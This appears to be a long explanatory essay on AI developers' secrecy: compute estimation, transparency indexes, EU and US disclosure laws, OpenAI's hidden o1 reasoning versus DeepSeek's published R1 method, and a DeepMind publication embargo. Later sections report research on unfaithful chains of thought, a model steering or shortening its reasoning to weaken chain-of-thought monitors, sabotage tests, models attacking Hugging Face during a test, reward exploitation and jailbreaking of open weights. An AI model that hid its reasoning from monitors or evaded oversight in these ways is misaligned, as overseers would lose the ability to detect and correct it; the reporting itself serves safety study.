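| Training compute | A chart and an appendix | Only as a ratio to smaller models |

OpenAI had not been fully open about GPT-3 either. It kept the weights and sold access to the model as a hosted service, and Brown and colleagues described two of the five training datasets only as "internet-based books corpora". But readers could work out the training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and by six, which gives about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-4 report doesn't include the figures needed for this calculation.

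OpenAI attributed the omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", but did not say which reason applied to which detail. It planned to share more details with additional third parties, who could advise it on weighing both concerns against the scientific value of openness, but it did not name them or set a date.

OpenAI's safety reason for withholding details of GPT-4 is harder to assess than its commercial one. A fraudster could not have afforded to train a copy, so the groups that publication would have helped most, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", were mainly other AI companies and a few governments. Helping them might have made the race that Bostrom warned about closer, which is a real safety concern. But both reasons justify hiding the same facts from the same rivals, so an outsider cannot tell which one led to the decision.

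The report was not secretive about everything. OpenAI published exam results, a long account of the model's risks and a free program for testing models. It also showed that it could predict GPT-4's performance before training had finished. It fitted this formula to much smaller models:

L = aCᵇ + c

Here L is the model's average prediction error at the end of training, C is the training compute, and c is the error that would remain however much compute the developer used. The smaller models used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the curve still predicted GPT-4's final error accurately. OpenAI argued that such forecasts matter for safety because they let a developer prepare for a model's abilities. But readers could not check or repeat the result, because the chart gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's and OpenAI measured the error on its own unpublished code.

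### Estimating what developers do not disclose

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, maintains a public database of AI models and estimates the training compute of many whose developers do not report it. Its guide to these estimates, *Estimation*, describes three methods. Epoch prefers to count operations from the model's size and data. If it lacks those details, it uses the chips and the training time, as in the first formula in the account of CVPR's form. If the developer discloses neither set of details, Epoch estimates compute from the model's test scores.

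For the third method, Epoch takes models with known compute and fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each test. It then reads off the compute that would produce the undisclosed model's score, and takes the median across all the tests. Suppose the curve for one test is:

score = 100 ÷ (1 + 10²⁵/C)

Solving for C gives 10²⁵ × score ÷ (100 − score), so a model that scores 70 probably used about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The method works poorly near the top of the curve. On this invented test, a score of 97 implies 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 98 implies 4.9 × 10²⁶, about 50% more. As models approach full marks on the standard tests, their scores become less useful for estimating compute.

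Epoch tested the method on models whose compute it knew, hiding each true figure in turn. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent range of 1.1 to 5.0. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-v2, the estimate was 4.6 times the true figure.

Epoch attaches a confidence label to each entry in its database.

| Label | 90 per cent range | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | The developer reported the figure, or only small assumptions were necessary |
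| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | Some details are ambiguous |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | Epoch had to guess the main quantities from plausible ranges |

Epoch estimates that GPT-4's training used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 67 times GPT-3's total. The figure relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time, and the guide gives it as an example of a speculative estimate. If it were off by up to a factor of 31 either way, the true total could be anywhere from 6.8 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In a separate list of very large models, Epoch labels the same estimate only "low-precision", so Epoch may be more confident in it than the guide suggests.

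Training compute is even harder to estimate for the newest models. Reasoning models do extra computing while they answer, which also raises their test scores, so Epoch does not use those scores to estimate their training compute. Better training methods may also let a recent model score higher than an older one trained with the same compute, so a curve fitted to older models would overestimate the recent model's compute. Epoch left the estimate blank for OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and said only that each had probably passed 10²⁵ FLOP.

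In September 2026, the largest training run Epoch knew of was still that of Grok 4, which xAI had released in July 2025. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch finds that the compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so larger runs have very probably taken place since Grok 4, but without enough public detail for Epoch to estimate their compute. *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on LessWrong, suggests 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a 2026 model that is "probably" Anthropic's Mythos 5, but this is one author's inference.

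For 2026, Epoch AI can more easily estimate a company's total computing power. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) draws on power use, financial filings and studies of data centres to estimate that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips (90 per cent range 1.3 to 2.2 million) and Anthropic 1.2 million (0.8 to 1.7 million). Of the five companies studied, only OpenAI had directly disclosed its capacity over time, which it gave as electrical power. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a list of its latest findings, adds that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

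These totals set only a loose upper limit on the compute used for any one model. A million H100s running for 90 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed would perform about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But the same chips also serve customers and run experiments, and in 2025 OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between serving customers and research. An outsider cannot tell whether one model used closer to a tenth of the million chips, which would be 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or half of them, which would be 1.5 × 10²⁷.

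### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Developers stopped reporting more than compute. Since October 2023, a team mainly from American universities has tried to measure the change across the industry with *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023). A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses. The team asks 100 questions about each developer's main model and awards a point for each one the developer has answered well enough in public. The score measures disclosure, not good conduct, so a company can earn a point by admitting something unflattering.

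In the 2025 edition, 34 questions concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and compute, 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release, and 36 cover its use and effects afterwards. All questions count equally, so a company gets as much credit for publishing an organisation chart as for disclosing its training compute.

| Edition | Developers | Average | Highest | Source of the information |
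|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The team's search of public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports written by the companies |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Company reports for seven, the team's own search for six |

The index itself caused part of the 2024 gain. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the team contacted 19 developers, and 14 submitted reports. These companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions, and several disclosed their training compute for the first time.

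The average then fell to 40.69, erasing nearly all that progress according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and France's Mistral 37, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between 2 and 6. These figures probably overstate how much companies withdrew. The researchers rewrote many of the questions in 2025 and added harder ones about data and use, so a company could have disclosed the same information as the year before and still scored lower. The average also included some companies scored for the first time, such as xAI, which tied for last place with 14 points.

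Individual cases are better evidence of a decline. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute (6 × 10²³ FLOP), energy use and carbon emissions, but in 2025 it disclosed none of them. Meta published no technical report for its flagship Llama 4 (Stanford University, 2025). Across the industry, companies revealed least about training data, training compute, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. None adequately reported how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers could not tell how much of a high score came from memorization.

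IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can answer almost all the questions and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other firms, which may demand such information before they buy, and it is not competing to build the most capable model. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one.

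Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reaches a similar conclusion from different data, Epoch's database. Of 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without their training code and only 4 came with code under an open-source licence. The most capable models were the least transparent, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclosed the parameters, dataset size or training time of several of their largest models. Epoch picks its notable models by hand, so the counts describe prominent models and not the whole field.

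Missing figures also distort trends in the published data. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but the companies with the largest models have stopped reporting theirs, and Stanford HAI warns that the real numbers have probably risen.

### Late and missing system cards

System cards were supposed to keep safety information public even as developers stopped explaining how they built their models. In 2023, leading companies promised the Biden administration that they would "publish reports for all new significant model public releases". But Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published any safety results, and in April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* pointed out that during those weeks nobody outside Google could be sure that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for dangerous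 abilities.

Google told the news site TechCrunch that the March version was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a model card once the model was generally available. OpenAI told the site that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get a separate card. The promise set no deadline and did not define "significant", so neither company clearly broke it. But people were already using the experimental Gemini, and calling it experimental did not change whatever risks it carried. OpenAI's reply has more merit if GPT-4.1 added little to the abilities of models it had already documented, though a card would have made that easier for outsiders to judge.

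### The European Union's rules

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, replaces promises with legal duties that apply to models based partly on their training compute. Under guidelines from the European Commission, which enforces these rules, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can produce language, or images or video from text. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that a model carries "systemic risk", meaning it could cause large-scale harm across the Union. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold or of learning that it will.

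The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

Article 53 requires developers to keep technical documentation for the Commission's AI Office and for national authorities. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a standard way to do this, the Model Documentation Form. It asks for:

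- the model's architecture, number of parameters, and types of input and output;
- the training process and the main design choices;
- the type, origin and amount of the data, and how the developer selected it;
- the training time, compute and energy use.

The form covers most of what OpenAI left out of its GPT-4 report. The developer keeps the form up to date but submits information from it only on request. The AI Office may ask for the parts it needs, stating the legal basis and purpose of its request. Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The developer also gives companies that build products on the model a shorter set of details about its abilities, limits and technical requirements. The code encourages developers to consider publishing some of this material but does not require it.

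A summary of training data is the main thing every developer must publish. Using the Commission's template, developers list the large public datasets, the general kinds of licensed and private data, and the internet domains that supplied the most text (the top 10 per cent, for larger companies). They give the total amount of data only in broad bands. A copyright holder can check the summary to see whether a website was a major source, but it isn't detailed enough for a researcher to rebuild the dataset.

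Developers of systemic-risk models must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the code give the office a safety framework and a report on each model. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but both must still obey the act.

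### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting operations used in later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

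A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. The developer must also publish a report, before or when it releases a new frontier model, that summarizes its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses.

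Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted text for five years. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 requires developers to publish the report no later than the model's release, which would have settled the argument about Google's timing. But the law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and neither Google nor OpenAI has said how much compute went into Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4.1. The law also does not require developers to publish their parameters, training data or compute, so a company could comply while leaving out everything that OpenAI withheld about GPT-4's construction.

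Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in March 2026 brought it close to California's law. Both laws use the same compute and revenue thresholds, require a public framework and a report on each new model, and allow redactions on similar grounds. The bill that the legislature first passed defined large developers as those that spent more than $100 million on training compute, a figure that outsiders can seldom check. Under the New York law, developers must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services.

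### Who learns what

| Item | Where | Who receives it | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, parameters, training compute and energy use | EU | The AI Office or national authorities, on request | No |
| Abilities, limits and technical requirements | EU | Companies that build on the model | Not required |
| Summary of training data | EU | Everyone | Yes |
| Notice that a model has passed 10²⁵ FLOP | EU | The Commission | The Commission must publish a list of such models |
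| Full safety framework and model report | EU, for companies that sign the code's safety chapter | The AI Office | A summary, where necessary |
| Safety framework | California, New York | Everyone | Yes, with redactions |
| Report on a new model | California, New York | Everyone | Yes, with redactions |
| Risks from a company's internal use of its models | California | The state's Office of Emergency Services | No |
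| Serious incidents | EU, California, New York | The AI Office or the state's office | No, though California publishes anonymised summaries |

The public therefore learns how a company says it manages risk, while details of how it built the model go to regulators, if they go to anyone. Under American law, even regulators don't receive most of those details. EU officials can ask for a model's training compute, but university researchers have to rely on Epoch's estimate.

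As a result, outsiders often cannot tell which models a law covers. Epoch identified 33 models that had probably passed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it could not rule out. It guesses that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the model may be above or below California's threshold. The number of unclear cases is likely to grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 81 models will have passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2028, with a 90 per cent range of 45 to 148.

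It is too early to say whether the laws have made companies more open. Wan and colleagues found that signatories of the EU code scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies. But the researchers finished scoring before October 2025, only weeks after the EU duties began and before SB 53 took effect. Companies that were already more open may also have been more willing to sign.

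### Should the details stay confidential?

Companies have a fair commercial argument for withholding even a model's training compute. A rival can learn little about the model's design from that figure alone, but can combine it with the model's test scores to see how efficiently the developer trains. If two models perform equally well and one took a third as much compute as the other, its developer has found better methods, and competitors know what to look for and perhaps whom to hire.

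Confidentiality may also get regulators better information. A company that expects its incident reports to be made public has a reason to keep them short and to define incidents narrowly. CVPR relied on similar reasoning when it promised authors that reviewers would not see their forms. Regulators, unlike researchers, can also demand documents and impose fines. Confidential filing is one practical way to make companies accountable without leaking sensitive information to rival labs or hostile states. A reader who commented on the Transformer article asked for such methods, complaining that calls for transparency had become "something of a mantra".

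Confidential disclosure, however, depends on officials who ask the right questions and understand the answers, and outsiders can't check whether they do. In 2025, OpenAI's own tests failed to catch that an update had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and the publication Transformer argued that outside experts might have noticed. A few officials with a confidential file could miss a similar problem just as easily. The AI Act allows the Commission to bring in independent experts, but it gives researchers no general right of access to pursue their own questions. The EU's Digital Services Act provides something close to such a right for the largest online platforms, which must give vetted researchers data for studying systemic risks.

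Secrecy also weakens research unrelated to copying a model. Researchers who study AI's energy use, or forecast which abilities will appear at the next level of compute, have to work with figures that may be wrong by a factor of 3, 10 or 31. Voluntary releases help, such as the pretraining scores that OpenAI published in November 2026, but a company can choose which figures to release and can stop at any time.

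Developers have a much stronger case for withholding some details than for withholding approximate training compute. A detailed data recipe or a description of how a company guards its weights could do real damage if the wrong people obtained it. Reporting that a model used between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP would give rivals only a rough idea of its efficiency, but would show the public that California's threshold applied. The EU already accepts broad bands for the amount of training data, and could do the same for compute without exposing a developer's methods.

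## OpenAI's hidden reasoning method and DeepSeek's published one

OpenAI's report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and training data. When the company released o1 eighteen months later, it also withheld a new training method and hid the text the model writes while working on a problem. About four months after that, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method with similar results.

### o1 and its hidden reasoning

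OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. Before it answers, o1 writes a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps in which it may identify a mistake or try another approach. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for strong American high-school mathematicians, o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems with one attempt at each. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12 per cent on average.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes o1's improved reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a model's attempts are scored and it becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. OpenAI showed that o1's accuracy rose with more training and with more time to think. It did not say which problems the model was trained on or how the attempts were scored. Rivals therefore learned the general approach and that it worked, but not how to carry it out.

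OpenAI showed users only a model-written summary of o1's reasoning. It said it had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought, for instance for signs that the model was manipulating someone. Monitoring works only if the text reflects what the model is doing. OpenAI therefore did not want to train the chain of thought to follow its policies or please users, and it did not want to show users the unfiltered text that might result.

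This is a good reason to hide the text from ordinary users, but not from safety researchers who agree to conditions. The competitive reason applies to everyone, including those researchers. The secrecy also annoyed paying customers. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Willison complained that OpenAI billed them for reasoning tokens they could not see.

### DeepSeek's method

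In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights, and described its training in a preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The company started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained only to predict text. The company first made an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, on questions whose answers a computer could check. For mathematics questions, a program compared the model's final answer with the correct one and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, a program ran the model's code on a set of tests.

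R1-Zero also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right format, but nothing scored the reasoning itself. The researchers excluded mathematical proofs because a program cannot easily tell whether one is correct. They also avoided using a second neural network to judge answers on these tasks, since a model in training tends to exploit the judge's mistakes.

For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and the training program compares each answer's reward with the others:

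advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four answers with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or +1, and each wrong answer has (0 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or −1. The program adjusts the model's weights to make the text of the correct answers more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. It limits how much one step can change these probabilities and applies a penalty if the model moves too far from an earlier version.

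If only one of the four answers is correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, so a rare success has a larger effect than a common one. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the comparison. The method therefore needs questions that the model can already solve some of the time.

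An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, normally needs a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict how well an answer will score. DeepSeek saved the memory and computing this network would use by comparing the model's answers to the same question with one another. In every training step, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. It also began to write longer chains of thought and to check its own work, although nobody had given it examples of this.

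R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples before reinforcement learning. It then fine-tuned on about 800,000 more examples and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

### Peer review and the cost of training

*Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in September 2025. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review. In response to the reviewers, DeepSeek described the model in less human terms and added details about its safety and the kinds of data it had used. The revised paper says the reinforcement learning data included 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming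 competition questions, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles.

DeepSeek did not publish the training data, so another group can follow the method but has to collect its own questions. The group also cannot search the base model's training text for leaked test problems or another company's outputs.

The supplementary material put the cost of training R1 at $294,000. That excludes the base model, which cost about $6 million. Particle.news' *Nature Publishes DeepSeek R1 Paper, Detailing $294,000 Training and H800 Cluster* reports that the final run took 80 hours on 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips. That is 40,960 chip-hours, which would cost about $82,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour, so the published total probably covers other training runs too. Such figures usually exclude salaries and early experiments. The $294,000 is a useful estimate of what another group would pay to add reasoning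 to a base model it already had, but it greatly understates the cost of developing R1 from scratch.

DeepSeek disclosed enough for outsiders to estimate the base model's training compute. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula, which multiplies the parameters used per token by the number of training tokens and then by 6, gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

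### Distillation

Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. If those outputs include a chain of thought, the second model can learn from each reasoning step as well as the final answer. DeepSeek openly used distillation to teach smaller models to reason, and released them along with R1.

The amount of text involved can be small. The 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 averaged 5,355 tokens each, for a total of 4.3 billion, or about 0.03 per cent of the text used to train the base model. A rival that collected a similar amount of o1's raw reasoning could have skipped much of the work of discovering how to produce it, so OpenAI had a clear competitive reason to hide the text. American companies and the US government have since accused Chinese developers of distilling leading American models, including by copying their chains of thought.

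In January 2025, news reports said researchers at OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on OpenAI's outputs. DeepSeek told *Nature*'s reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that some web pages in the base model's training data contained many answers written by those models, but said DeepSeek had not deliberately included them.

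Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, could not completely rule out that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's reasoning. But he thought reinforcement learning was probably enough by itself, based on other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work. Those attempts are good evidence that DeepSeek did not need to copy OpenAI, but they don't show whether it did. If Tunstall is right, hiding the chain of thought could keep rivals from copying it but could not stop them from discovering the method themselves.

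### What a lead of a few months is worth

R1 roughly matched the scores OpenAI had announced for o1 four months earlier.

| Test | o1, September 2024 | R1, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt per problem | 74.4% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 77.3% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating (competitive programming) | 1,673 | 2,029 |

Each company tested its own model, so small differences in their results mean little. The first outside copy of GPT-2 also took about four months, but its maker had OpenAI's published method to follow. DeepSeek had no published method from OpenAI, though it had a head start because its researchers had introduced their group-scoring method in February 2024. The four months are therefore only a rough measure of how long OpenAI's secret would have lasted if DeepSeek had started from nothing.

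After DeepSeek published R1, other developers could read a working method. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, thought R1 might have inspired almost all the reinforcement-learning research on language models in 2025. By September of that year, people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times from Hugging Face. Publication helped many developers besides DeepSeek, which is a serious drawback for anyone who worries about an AI race.

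The gap between o1 and R1 was not unusual. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. That estimate is now a year old, and it may understate closed developers' lead. It relies on test scores, which some developers optimise their models for, and it excludes stronger models that companies use only internally.

A few months' lead on methods is useful to a company but seldom decisive. Kembery cited an average rate of improvement that doubles efficiency every 8.4 months. At that rate, four months of progress multiplies efficiency by about 1.4 (2^(4/8.4)), so a rival without those improvements would need 40 per cent more compute for the same result, which a rich competitor could afford. In the meantime, the leader may still win customers who don't switch later.

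How much the lead helps safety depends on what the developer does with it. The safeguards in Bostrom's example took six extra months, which is longer than the lead. Fixing a known software flaw takes less time. OpenAI says its 2026 model GPT-6 Astra can find previously unknown flaws in well-protected systems. If open-weight models reached that level three months later, software companies with early access to Astra would have three months to find and patch their own flaws. Those months would be wasted if the developer kept the model to itself and nobody prepared.

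### Safety research on visible reasoning

R1 let outsiders study a reasoning model's full chain of thought, including whether it accurately reflects the model's reasons. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They asked each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so an accurate chain of thought would have mentioned the hint.

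R1 mentioned the hint in 39 per cent of these cases and Claude in 25 per cent. When the hint came with a message that someone had obtained the answer through unauthorised access, R1 mentioned it 19 per cent of the time and Claude 41 per cent. A monitor that read only the chains of thought would have missed the hint's influence in most cases. The test may exaggerate the problem for harder tasks, because a model can follow a hint without much reasoning, whereas a complicated plan may require it to write down its steps.

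Anthropic ran this experiment on R1 as well as Claude, which showed that the problem was not limited to one company's training. Anyone can download R1 and repeat the R1 half of the experiment. Researchers could not have tested o1 in the same way, because they saw only a summary of its reasoning.

Hidden reasoning still hampers professional evaluators. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, could read Astra's chain of thought for two days in 2026. It had no such access to the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so when it measured how often Astra recognised that it was being tested, it had to use the older GPT-5.5 for comparison.

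DeepSeek's openness also gives some support to OpenAI's argument against showing users the raw text. In the last stage of training, DeepSeek rewarded R1 for harmlessness in its reasoning as well as its answer, which is the kind of training OpenAI had wanted to avoid. DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for reasoning in one language and had people rewrite early examples in a natural, conversational style, mainly to make the product pleasant to use. Guo and colleagues warned that the resulting style might lead users to trust the model too much. R1's chain of thought may therefore be a less reliable guide to its behaviour than unaltered text would be, and researchers can allow for this only because DeepSeek described the training.

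Open weights also create a direct safety risk. DeepSeek acknowledged that people could jailbreak R1 into giving dangerous instructions, that better reasoning could make such instructions more practical, and that further fine-tuning could weaken the model's protections. It rated R1's own safety as moderate, comparable to GPT-4o's, and much better when combined with a separate risk-control system. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave that system out.

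### Recurrent depth and GPT-6 Astra

Published capability research can also make future models harder to monitor. Researchers have long published work on how AI systems might reason or communicate in numbers that people cannot read. Olson, in *Altman's Opaque AI Is creating a new security dilemma*, traces this work to a 2017 paper by Jacob Andreas and colleagues, who called such messages "neuralese" and built a tool to translate them. Academics have published work on "looped transformers" since 2023. In 2025 Geiping and colleagues described one that could reuse the same layers up to 64 times for each token.

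In September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used a similar technique, called recurrent depth, in Astra. An ordinary transformer passes information through each of its layers once and then produces a token. To reason for longer, it has to write out intermediate steps, which people can read. A looped transformer sends the information through some of its layers several times before it produces the next token, and the extra passes produce no text. A model that runs 32 layers twice has the same depth as a 64-layer model but needs to store only half as many layers.

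Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future …*, reported that several experts were more worried about the precedent Astra set than about Astra itself. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network noted that investigators had relied heavily on chains of thought to work out how OpenAI's models came to attack Hugging Face during a test that July. Recurrent depth is also commercially attractive because it makes a model cheaper to run and, since less of the reasoning appears as text, harder to distil.

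OpenAI has not published Astra's design, so outsiders cannot tell how much the company used the published research. Its staff may have developed the technique themselves. That research also helped outsiders judge the danger quickly. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post written the day after the news, used published experiments to argue that companies might not gain much from hundreds of loops. It cited a recent large looped model that used only two loops. The argument is tentative because the post took most of these findings from an AI model's summary, and its author had not read most of the papers.

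OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He said that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, but for reasons other than changes in architecture.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms the decline. In ordinary tests, a monitor that read only the chain of thought was worse at detecting misbehaviour by Astra than by GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra's chains of thought were shorter and left out the evidence. OpenAI also tested whether its models would follow instructions about how to reason, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9 per cent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 in 1.7 per cent. When told not to reason about a history question,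 Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk in its chain of thought and still answered correctly.

OpenAI found no sign, however, that Astra could conceal complicated reasoning inside unrelated text. In one set of sabotage tests, a sensitive monitor with access to both Astra's actions and its reasoning caught nearly every attempt. Astra was also more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to follow security restrictions, and OpenAI gave this as its reason for releasing Astra despite the decline.

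OpenAI said it was "quite confident" that changes to the architecture did not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. That statement covers only part of the decline, because Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning at all. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks it can manage this way may have become about ten times longer. OpenAI found that this ability and control over the chain of thought had increased together, and was still investigating why.

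The post on Astra's architecture cites an estimate that a model with 1.3 times as many layers can handle tasks twice as long without a chain of thought. At that rate, doubling the layers would allow tasks about six times as long (1.3^2.6 ≈ 2, and 2^2.6 ≈ 6). The estimate is uncertain, and repeating old layers probably helps less than adding new ones. Outsiders also do not know how deep GPT-5.6 Sol was, so they cannot tell how much of Astra's lower monitorability came from depth. The evidence does not show that the published research was to blame, but outsiders cannot check OpenAI's explanation either.

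Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, asked whether OpenAI could easily increase the number of loops in a model it had already trained. If so, a company could increase its models' hidden reasoning without announcing a new design. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard with precise technical specifications. A standard could require developers to publish the maximum depth at which they run each model. Publishing that figure would reveal much less to rivals than publishing a training method, and outsiders could see whether models were doing more of their reasoning without words.

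## Google DeepMind's publication embargo and the commercial reasons for silence

When OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, it cited competition as one of several reasons. Scientists at Google DeepMind have described publication rules that mainly protect the business. DeepMind had been one of the most influential publishers of AI research. Sifted credited it with 12 per cent of the most-cited AI papers of 2022, more than Microsoft or Stanford.

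### What the Financial Times reported

On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary of the report, states that researchers now needed several approvals for a paper. The company also held back "strategic" papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) for six months.

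The scientists said DeepMind blocked some papers altogether. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* mentions work in which Google's models performed worse than others, and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, including ChatGPT. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind's managers feared that publishing a rival's weaknesses would look hostile.

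DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the field. A person close to the company told the Financial Times that DeepMind did not block papers on security flaws, but gave the affected companies a chance to fix the flaws before publication. That contradicts what the scientists said about the paper on ChatGPT, and outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the paper.

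The general account is better supported than the individual cases. DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed, and some of the sources still worked there, so the account doesn't depend only on former employees, who may hold grudges. But the company has not published the rules, so nobody outside it knows how it defines "strategic" or what share of its papers it delays.

### The transformer paper

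People explaining the embargo nearly always mention *Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 paper by eight researchers, most of them at Google. It introduced the transformer, now standard in language models. Earlier language networks mostly read text one word at a time, so the computer had to finish each step before starting the next. In a transformer, each word can draw information directly from the others, and during training the computer can process all the words at once. This let developers spread the work over many chips and train much larger models.

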